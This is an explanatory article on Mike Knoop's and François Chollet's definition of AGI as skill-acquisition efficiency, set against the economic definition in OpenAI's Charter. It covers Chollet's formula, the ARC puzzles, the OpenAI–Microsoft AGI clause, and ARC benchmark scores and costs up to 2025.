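# Mike Knoop's definition of AGI as efficient skill acquisition

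## What is Knoop's definition of AGI, and where does it come from?

Mike Knoop defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire new skills efficiently. AI researchers use the term for a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build one, but the field has no agreed test for when somebody has succeeded. The best-known definition, which OpenAI made popular, is a system that can do most economically valuable work. Knoop focuses instead on how a system acquires its abilities, and above all on how quickly it can learn a new task.

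Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications so that people who cannot program can automate routine work. He took his definition of AGI from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who argued for it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). According to the notes for *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI*, a June 2024 episode of the podcast No Priors, Knoop thinks Chollet "got it right".

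### Knoop's route to the definition

In another podcast interview that month, Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop said he first came across Chollet in 2020, on a podcast where Chollet was explaining the paper. Knoop found it interesting but set it aside because he was busy at Zapier.

Knoop was running product and engineering at Zapier when he read a January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The result surprised him because he thought he had already accounted for everything such models could do. So he gave up his place on the executive team and returned to hands-on AI research with a co-founder, partly to find out for himself whether the field was on the path to AGI.

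Building AI products led Knoop to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. He needed to know which weaknesses would disappear as models grew and which ones Zapier's engineers would have to work around. He found that AI systems were approaching human scores faster and faster on most benchmarks. He then looked again at the test Chollet had published with his paper, a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI). He expected the same trend, but AI systems still scored well below people, and their progress was slowing.

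Knoop took this as strong evidence for the definition because a test built on it had remained unsolved for five years while AI systems solved others. That evidence no longer holds, since the leading models of November 2026 score 98.5% on the test's original version, according to the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

In June 2024 Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize, a public competition with more than a million dollars in prizes for an open-source system that could beat the ARC test. Greg Kamradt, whom Knoop recruited by direct message to help run it, describes its beginnings in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*. By his account, Chollet was already on board, and the competition was modeled on the contest Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had set up for reading the charred scrolls of Herculaneum. Few people in AI had given ARC much attention until then, according to the computer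 scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. Knoop and Chollet paid for the first year themselves. They then turned the project into a non-profit foundation, and ARC Prize announced Kamradt as its president. Knoop and Chollet have also founded an AI company, Ndea, so both have a stake in the argument over what AGI means.

### Why skill is not intelligence

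Chollet bases his argument on the history of game-playing machines. In the 1970s many researchers believed that a machine would need the whole range of rational thought to play chess well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its makers had learned very little about the mind from building it.

According to Chollet, the mistake was to apply to machines an inference that works only for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. That makes skill at chess fair evidence of a person's intelligence. A machine can acquire the same skill by other means, and Chollet says developers can "buy" it in two ways.

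One way to give a system skill without making it intelligent is to supply priors, meaning whatever is built into it before it meets a task. An engineer who solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. The other way is to supply experience, the data or practice a system receives while learning. Chollet imagines a simple lookup table that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game without understanding anything. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters,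 and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to learn many unfamiliar things. Knoop illustrated this by telling his two interviewers that he could teach them a new card game in about an hour, whereas the builders of a system that wins at Go or poker have to start from nothing for the next game. That is somewhat overstated, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm. However, it had to train from scratch on each, over millions of games.

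### The formula

Chollet turns the idea into a quantity. The intelligence of a system, on his definition, is its skill-acquisition efficiency over some scope of tasks, once one has accounted for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He writes it in the terms of algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a system that has to reach a sufficient level of skill, and with most of Chollet's subscripts left out, the formula is:

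$$I = \underset{\text{tasks } T}{\text{average}}\;\left[\,\omega\,\theta \sum_{\text{successful } C} p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

*T* is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback through which the system learns, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, so a system that learns a task only sometimes scores lower than one that always does. Without the weights and averages, each task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

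The scope is the set of tasks included in the average. Chollet holds that intelligence has no meaning without a scope, and that the choice of scope is subjective. A measure of human-like intelligence should use tasks that matter to people.

Generalization difficulty (*GD*) measures how far the test departs from the training. The starting point is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, together with everything the system contained at the start. *GD* is how much more information is needed to produce the shortest program that solves the test, as a fraction of that program's length. It is zero when the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test. Chollet gives an example with three labelled points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A learner that has seen only the first two might adopt the rule "true if above zero" and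 get the third wrong. A learner that keeps its old data and copies the label of the nearest known point would get it right, but would need a longer program.

Priors (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Only relevant information counts, so facts unrelated to the task add almost nothing to *P*. Chollet's descriptions of *GD* and priors do not quite match his equations. He describes *GD* as the part of the solution that is explained and priors as the part that is unexplained, but the equations measure the opposite. The equations, rather than his descriptions, fit the rest of his argument.

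Experience (*E*) is the sum, over all training steps, of the relevant information that the system receives and has not yet absorbed. Suppose a fast learner learns enough in ten steps and a slow learner needs 90 more of the same. Chollet counts ten steps against the fast learner and all 100 against the slow one.

In an example with invented numbers, three systems, A, B and C, reach the same skill on one task. To keep the sum simple, value times skill is 1 and each system has a single curriculum that always succeeds. A and B start with the same built-in knowledge and see the same examples, but B has to go over them several times. C's developers wrote most of the solution into it beforehand.

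| System (invented) | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the three equally. On Chollet's measure, A is 2.4 times as intelligent as B, only because it needed less experience. C comes last because its built-in knowledge increases the denominator and also leaves C with hardly anything to generalize, which reduces the numerator.

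The formula does not include computing power. Chollet says others might want to add the efficient use of computation, time and energy, but he limits his own measure to information. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet discusses using approximations, and concedes that fully accounting for a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, after limited practice. He designed ARC to meet those conditions.

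### An ARC puzzle

One puzzle in the paper consists of pairs of coloured grids. In the first grid of each pair, a red shape and a blue shape lie apart. In the second, the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver studies a few such pairs, a little over three on average across the set, and then receives a new first grid without its partner. The solver has to work out the unstated rule and construct the missing grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell from ten colours. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30. The original rules allow three attempts and give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

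To understand this puzzle, a solver must see a patch of red cells as an object, expect it to remain the same object when it moves, and know what contact is. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke call these concepts core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire in early childhood with little or no teaching. Chollet draws on four groups of them, concerning objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and elementary geometry. Another puzzle in the paper requires counting to find the shape that appears most often, but quantities in ARC stay below about ten. The puzzles use no words, or even arrows, because an arrow is a symbol that people have to learn. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's standing page about its tests, explains that a puzzle in English would disadvantage people who do not know the language and any AI without extensive training on text.

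Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge controls for priors. To limit experience, Chollet made all 1,000 original puzzles different from one another and kept 200 private, so that developers could not solve them in advance and program in the answers. His evidence in 2019 that people could solve the puzzles was thin, because it showed only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. He also acknowledged that ARC does not quantify generalization difficulty, and that psychologists have yet to settle which knowledge is innate. The original ARC score is therefore the percentage of puzzles solved, which is related to the quantity in the formula but is not a calculation of it.

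### How the wording has changed

Knoop and his organisation have changed their short public definitions of AGI since the launch. In 2024 the ARC Prize website described AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems". By November 2025 the site described it as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans", and that wording was still there in November 2026. In ARC Prize's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, Kamradt defined AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Knoop reviewed the post before publication but did not write it.

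The 2024 wording doesn't specify how efficient the learning must be, and even a dog learns new skills with some efficiency. This is close to Chollet's paper, which treats general intelligence as a spectrum and calls it unsound to pursue AGI "in an absolute sense". The later wordings add a comparison to humans, which turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. This is also consistent with the paper, where Chollet uses "general" AI to mean AI about as general as human intelligence and says that researchers need a definite threshold within a chosen scope. In December 2024 he offered a different human yardstick, saying that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Knoop quoted this with approval in his review of the 2025 contest for ARC Prize (2025).

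The September 2026 wording also sets a very wide scope. If AGI means acquiring *any* skill a human can, a system doesn't qualify if there is even one such skill that it can't learn, or learns more slowly than people do. Chollet's formula, by contrast, takes an average, so a system can make up for failing one task by doing very well on another. The 2025 sentence names no range of tasks. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 wording mentions the "open-ended problems" of 2024, and no term in the formula corresponds to them.

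Knoop gave his shortest version in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he defined AGI as "the efficiency of acquiring new skills" and added "That's it." This version leaves out much of the formula. It sets no scope, so it doesn't specify which skills matter. It omits generalization difficulty, so a system could do well by quickly learning small variations on what it already knows. It also omits priors, so a model that had absorbed most of the internet and a child who had not would be rated equally if both needed the same number of examples.

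One of the interviewers, Pat Grady, asked Knoop whether efficiency meant computing power or data. Knoop warned that he would probably summarise Chollet's research badly, and referred listeners to the paper as the "source of truth". He then gave a fuller answer, saying that an efficient system can start from core knowledge and a small set of training data and handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. In his review of the 2025 contest he used a narrower measure, equating learning efficiency with action efficiency, which compares the number of moves an agent needs to complete a game level with the number needed by people playing it for the first time. This measures the agent's experience inside the game but not what it knew beforehand.

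## Why does Knoop reject defining AGI by economic value?

Knoop rejects the economic definition because he thinks a system could meet it by accumulating skills, without being able to learn new ones efficiently. He does not object to building such a system, but he objects to calling it AGI.

### The definition and its origin

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of the company's principles published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

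Knoop words the definition more loosely than the Charter does. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he described a system that can do the majority of economically useful work. Such a system might need close supervision and only match the people it replaces, whereas the Charter requires a system to be autonomous and outperform humans. In *The ARC Prize*, a July 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Knoop included "outperform" but still left out autonomy.

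The Charter doesn't define "most" work. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines have since taken over most of their tasks. Nobody would say that farm machinery now does half of all valuable work, because people moved to other jobs and the economy grew. If "most" refers to the jobs that exist before automation, a fairly narrow set of machines might qualify as AGI. If it refers to whatever work is valuable after the economy has adjusted, the standard changes each time machines take over a task.

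In both interviews, Knoop discussed the economic definition alongside another popular view, that AGI is impossible to define but people will know it when they see it. He rejects that view too, arguing that researchers need a definition before they can build a benchmark, and that a society needs benchmarks to measure progress and set goals.

Knoop suggested that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla might have coined the economic definition, but there is little evidence for this. Khosla used similar words in Fortune (2025), predicting that within five years AI would be able to do 80% of "any economically valuable job", but that was seven years after the Charter. According to Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, he first invested in OpenAI in 2019, also after the Charter. Khosla had been writing about AI since about 2013, so he may have said something similar earlier.

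The idea is older still. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an "employment test" proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. Nilsson wanted AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute dates his proposal to 2005. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a 1997 definition that required AI to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

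### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

Knoop also said that the economic definition was written into OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's future technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The agreement did have such a cut-off. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

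However, the contract seems to have defined AGI differently from the Charter. In December 2024, after Knoop's interviews, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This definition measures earnings rather than the work a system can do, so a company could meet it with one very popular narrow product, or miss it with a system that could do every job but faced cheap competitors.

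In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised them for disclosing neither the panel's criteria nor its members. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from those words that the clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it had.

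### Jobs and accumulated skill

Knoop calls the economic definition "a fine goal", and in June 2024 he thought existing kinds of AI model might be close to reaching it. He counted this against the definition, arguing that if such models could do most paid work, we would have learned more about people's jobs than about general intelligence. He went further with Labenz, saying that the narrow AI of the time could already achieve the goal. In his view, a definition that narrow AI can meet gives researchers no reason to pursue generality.

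On its own, this argument is circular because it assumes that a system able to do most jobs might still be narrow. Someone who accepts the economic definition would say that doing most jobs is what makes a system general. Knoop needs a separate reason to deny this, and he finds it in Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. On that view, having many skills doesn't show that a system could learn another by itself.

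Suppose a company records millions of hours of work in each of a thousand occupations and trains a separate program for each. Together the programs outperform people at most paid work. The Charter speaks of "systems" in the plural, so the collection could qualify as AGI. But when a new occupation appears, the company has to record more work and train another program. On Chollet's account, this shows the general intelligence of the company's engineers rather than of the programs.

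In 2024 ARC Prize called the economic definition "consensus but wrong" on its website. It now calls the definition "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". The newer wording is easier to defend, because a poor measure of intelligence may still be a good measure of something else that matters.

### The argument from games

Knoop's main illustration contrasts a person who picks up a new card game in an hour with AI developers who have to start again for each game. He named systems that could beat people at Go, chess, poker and Diplomacy, and said nobody could simply retrain one of them to win at another game.

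As a literal claim about algorithms, this was already false when he made it. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, given the rules of each game but no human strategy. Its successor, MuZero, learned the same three games in 2019 without a built-in copy of the rules, as well as dozens of Atari video games. Another DeepMind system, Student of Games, plays the board game Scotland Yard and three of Knoop's four examples: chess, Go and poker. The fourth, Diplomacy, in which players negotiate with one another, is not among its games.

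His point about efficiency is stronger. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Its developers could reuse the algorithm for shogi, but AlphaZero had to learn the game from scratch, with no benefit from having mastered chess.

Even so, an AI system does not always need enormous amounts of practice. In 2021, EfficientZero, a system based on MuZero, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours, and its median score was slightly above the human benchmark. Those games are much simpler than chess, and the system still learned each one separately.

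The comparison also overstates how efficiently people learn. An adult who learns a card game in an hour has usually played others, and already understands suits, turns and bluffing. In the June 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel made a similar objection about mathematics, which children learn through years of drills. Chollet agreed that reasoning requires knowledge and memory. His formula would count the adult's earlier card games as priors, so the hour of practice is only part of what the adult needed to learn the game. Counting these priors narrows the gap with AlphaZero, but a large gap remains.

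Language models are a harder case for Knoop because they can take on some new tasks without retraining. Patel's example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after its developers put a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. If models could really learn from their prompts, he said, they would do well on ARC puzzles. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it stopped being convincing once models solved nearly all of the original puzzles.

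### The case for the economic definition

For many purposes, it makes no difference how a system acquired its abilities. A translator who loses work to an AI system is no better off if the system needed a trillion words of training instead of a thousand. In his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz accepted that ARC had exposed a real weakness in language models, but argued that if a system is fast and cheap enough to compete with people, it will hardly matter in practice whether it solves problems by brute force.

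METR chose a work-based definition of AGI because the effects it discusses depend on what a system can do. Its briefing uses AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that take months. It then discusses how such a system could affect employment and help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd explains why human-level ability across most work is a natural threshold. AI that can do a narrower range of work makes human workers more productive, as earlier technologies did. AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, and could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future.

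In standard growth models, new ideas raise output, and higher output funds the search for more ideas. The number of human researchers limits the speed of this cycle. A technology that fully automated innovation would remove that limit, and growth could accelerate sharply. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning to argue that this century could be the most important in history. He added that such an acceleration didn't require AGI, because a collection of narrower systems could be enough if together they automated scientific and technological progress.

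A supporter of Chollet's definition can reply that innovation requires efficient learning, since researchers keep running into problems nobody has seen before. If so, the two definitions would count much the same systems as AGI. But choosing a definition can't settle whether research requires this ability.

Patel pressed Chollet on the same question about ordinary jobs, asking when a boss would first notice that a programmer had been secretly replaced with a language model. Chollet answered "Probably on the first day", because programmers deal with unfamiliar problems all the time. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

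Patel then described a hypothetical company that trains a model on recordings of every remote worker's screen. The model leaves all the remote workers unemployed and produces trillions of dollars of output. Patel asked whether Chollet would still call this memorization, and Chollet said yes. He argued that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change, and that a system needs intelligence when it faces change, novelty or uncertainty.

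Knoop finds the economic definition too easy to meet because he thinks narrow AI can do most paid work. Chollet thought that many jobs could be automated in principle, but that a job such as programming involves constant novelty. The more novelty ordinary jobs contain, the harder they are to do with stored skills alone. More novelty would therefore make the economic definition a better test of efficient skill acquisition, which both men care about, and would weaken Knoop's objection.

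Patel also complained that Chollet applied a double standard. We say that a child who can solve any algebra problem has *learned* algebra, but Chollet says that a model that can do the same has memorized it. Chollet replied that people memorize too, including much of what they learn at school. The difference for him is that people can also work out a new method when they have none stored. The distinction is reasonable, but a list of completed jobs won't show it unless some of those jobs were new to the system.

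### A definition based on human abilities

Knoop described two popular views of AGI but left out a third kind of definition, which compares AI with people across a range of mental tasks. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed one in 2023 that ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they can match or outperform on non-physical tasks, whether or not anyone would pay for the work.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They adapt tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and perception. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological account of how human mental abilities fit together. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100%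 represents the human level.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57% on this scale. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had serious weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. The memory weakness partly supports Knoop, since a system that can't retain what it learns will struggle to build up new skills.

But the score treats knowledge differently from Chollet's formula. Suppose developers train a model on every medical textbook. Its knowledge score may rise under the 2025 definition, and under the Charter the training brings it closer to AGI if it then does medical work better than doctors. In Chollet's formula, whatever the model already knows about a medical task counts as priors, so it has to achieve more to earn the same score. Because the 2025 definition's weights are equal, a system with no long-term memory could score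 90%. It would still fall short of AGI, but the total would understate how much it lacked. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some important abilities are hard to turn into a test.

### Research funding and AI policy

Knoop thinks the definition of AGI affects which research people fund. In 2024 he thought the commercial success of language models had drawn money and attention away from new ideas. He told Sequoia Capital that the leading AI companies had an interest in promoting the story that scale was all anyone needed, because it discouraged competitors. He believed most of these companies were privately working on new ideas. They had also stopped sharing their methods. He complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail, whereas laboratories had openly shared the research that led to such models for six or seven years.

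The economic definition makes spending on larger models look like progress towards AGI, since each new task a model can do brings it closer to the goal. On Knoop's definition, a larger model counts as progress only if it learns more efficiently. He funded the ARC Prize because he believed that a shortage of ideas was holding the field back and that a prize could attract outsiders who had some. Winners have to publish their code so that others can build on it. His argument for redirecting money relied on the fact that ARC scores were barely rising at the time, so it was open to revision when they rose.

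Knoop also concludes that regulators should look at what AI systems can and can't do before deciding what to allow. He described the fear of a disastrous outcome from superintelligence as a "mythical story" that people had reached by reasoning instead of evidence. He told The Cognitive Revolution that thinking about hypothetical futures was a very poor way to make policy. He fears that acting too early would cut off good futures along with bad ones, and might prevent the new ideas that AGI requires.

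He thinks AGI will arrive in steps, which would leave time for this approach. He expects the first efficient learner to have "boring" uses, such as making office automation reliable enough to run without supervision, and society could adjust its rules as each new ability appeared. Labenz was less sure. He suggested that a small program that could solve ARC puzzles for a cent might have no room for the understanding of human values that large language models learn from text, and might be dangerous if it pursued open-ended goals.

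Knoop's view of policy does not follow from his definition. Someone could accept the definition and still want rules in place before AGI exists, especially if they expect it to arrive suddenly. The definition even creates a difficulty for his approach, because a list of what a system can and can't do is a list of its skills, which Knoop considers a poor guide to intelligence. If AGI quickly learns things its developers never anticipated, observing its present abilities would give a regulator little warning of what it could do a week later.

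## Why does efficiency matter, and what did the tests show up to 2025?

Knoop includes efficiency in his definition to rule out brute force. He told Sequoia Capital that if AGI only had to acquire skills, however wastefully, a system could qualify by trying every possible program until one worked. By contrast, he said, people who watch themselves solve an ARC puzzle will notice that their intuition suggests perhaps three to five possible rules, which they then check in their heads.

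Early ARC programs used brute force. Their developers studied the public puzzles and wrote a library of 100 to 200 small operations, such as rotating a shape. A program then tried sequences of operations until one turned the first grid of every example pair into the second, and applied that sequence to the new grid. With 150 operations, there are about 500 million sequences of four steps and 76 billion of five. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the test's third version, a program of this kind won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%.

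Chollet's formula does not rule out brute-force search, because it leaves out computing power. A program with almost nothing built in could look at three example pairs and try every possible rule. Its priors and experience would both be tiny, so it would score very well if it ever found the right rule, even after a thousand years of searching. Knoop's argument therefore needs a separate limit on computing power.

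### The limits in the 2024 contest

In the 2024 contest, teams submitted their programs through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each program had 12 hours to solve 100 hidden puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle, on a single P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor. Knoop called the time limit a "forcing function of efficiency" in the interview with Patel. The first team to reach 85% would win $500,000.

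The programs also had no internet access, so they couldn't use commercial models such as GPT-4o. Knoop said this rule was mainly meant to prevent cheating and keep the hidden puzzles from leaking. He admitted that nobody knew how much computing power a solution would need. The organisers had already more than doubled the time allowed in earlier contests, and he expected to raise the limit again.

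The limit applied only to those 12 hours, and a team could train its model for as long as it liked beforehand. Jack Cole, who developed the leading approach of mid-2024, had trained his model on millions of computer-generated puzzles. Chollet told Patel that it would be cheating to generate so many puzzles that some were bound to resemble the hidden ones. In his formula, such training counts as experience and lowers the score. The contest limited computing power, which is not part of the formula, but left experience unlimited.

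### ARC's survival as evidence

In June 2024 Knoop said the fact that ARC had gone unbeaten since 2019 was "probably the strongest set of empirical evidence" for Chollet's definition. He thought AI systems could beat most other benchmarks largely by memorization, and inferred that ARC measured what those systems lacked.

But ARC may have remained unsolved partly because few people were working on it. When Knoop asked friends and researchers around San Francisco, about nine in ten knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten had heard of ARC. Patel suggested that language models might also struggle because they receive the coloured grids as strings of digits, which people would find hard to read too. Chollet replied that models can handle the format, since they do well on small variations of puzzles they have trained on. He thought they struggled with unfamiliar rules.

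Knoop told The Cognitive Revolution that the best scores were also very low on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. Those low scores don't show that intelligence is the ability to fix software. Knoop thought ARC was different because Chollet had started with a definition of intelligence and built the test to fit it. That is a good reason to take ARC seriously, but it means the test depends on the definition and doesn't support it.

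If the failure of AI systems to solve ARC was evidence for the definition, then solving it should mean either that AGI has arrived or that the evidence was weaker than it seemed. Chollet, who was more cautious than Knoop, told Patel before the contest that ARC might have flaws and that even a legitimate solution would probably be only a milestone on the way to AGI. When an OpenAI model passed 85% six months later, he wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI".

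The way ARC scores rose is better evidence for Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence than the length of time they stayed low. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Yet the scores of OpenAI's models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Scores jumped when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it. This suggests that ARC measured something that larger models did not gain from training alone.

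The entrants in the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force. Chollet and colleagues concede that nearly half of the test may therefore have rewarded computing power instead of efficient reasoning, which weakens this evidence.

### Scores and costs

Cole's approach had raised the record to about 39% by late June 2024. For each new puzzle, his program created variations of the examples and briefly trained the model on them before it answered. Chollet said the model solved only 1% or 2% without this step. The contest's winning team, the ARChitects, also adapted its model to each puzzle and reached 53.5%.

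In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% when o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% when it made 1,024. The higher setting used 172 times as much computing power to gain about 12 percentage points. At that setting, o3 produced an average of 57 million tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle, while a person makes three to five guesses. Chollet still argued that brute force did not explain the result, because GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of computing power.

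OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 per puzzle at the lower setting and $3,400 at the higher one. It later raised these estimates to $200 and $20,000, then lowered them to $26 and $4,560 in December 2025. Paying a person cost about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

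Whether o3 matched human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Two early testers had scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, which was also the contest's target. An independent study of 1,729 online workers found an average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

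ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The designers kept the same format but removed every puzzle that an entrant had solved in 2020. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or contain symbols the solver has to interpret. In one, coloured rectangles with holes form a key, and a shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes as it does.

In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) estimated that o3's score at the lower setting would fall from 75.7% to about 4%, while the average person's would fall only from 64.2% to 60%. The difference is partly a product of the design, because ARC Prize had studied where reasoning models failed and written puzzles to exploit those failures.

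More than 400 people tried the new puzzles in person, earning $115 to $150 a session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. This came to $17 per puzzle, although ARC Prize thinks $2 to $5 would be possible. The human score of 100% that ARC Prize lists means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. No individual scored 100%.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
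| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 39% | not published |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects (contest winner) | 53.5% | $0.25 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, lower setting | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, higher setting | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| – | ARC-AGI-1 | Average person | 64.2% | about $5 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC (contest winner) | 24% | $0.20 |
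| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system | 54% | about $30 |
| – | ARC-AGI-2 | Average person | 60% | $17 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The company Poetiq wrote software that has an existing model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, propose a solution, then check and revise it repeatedly. On its own, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, so the extra attempts added 23 points for almost 40 times the cost.

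### How Knoop's view changed

In June 2024 Knoop described language models as a very elaborate form of memorization and doubted that they could solve ARC on their own. The o3 result changed his mind about what such models could become. In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), he called o3 "the first practical, general implementation of a computer adapting to novel unseen problems". In his December 2025 review of that year's contest for ARC Prize, he ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

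Knoop now thought that AI could reliably automate a task without new science if the model knew enough about the subject and there was a way to check its answers. Mathematics and programming often meet both conditions, and AI systems had excelled at international contests in these subjects that year.

But Knoop also argued that a model's reasoning was tied to its knowledge, whereas human reasoning was not. He exaggerates the contrast. A person who knows no chemistry cannot reason their way to a new drug, and Chollet himself had told Patel that reasoning needs building blocks from memory. Knoop's point is stronger as a claim about degree, since people seem to need far fewer examples than models do before they can reason about something new.

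His most concrete evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. Models receive ARC grids as digits from 0 to 9, which ARC's website displays as colours. ARC Prize's instructions to the model mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, but in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching ARC's colours.

Knoop concluded that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC material. That material need not have included the hidden puzzles, because the public ones and many people's attempts to solve them are online. But if the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, training on the public ones can be enough for a model to do well. Knoop called this overfitting on knowledge. He believed it was raising scores on both versions of ARC, but couldn't tell by how much, or whether developers were doing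 it deliberately. On Chollet's formula, a score raised this way would indicate less intelligence than the same score achieved without such training.

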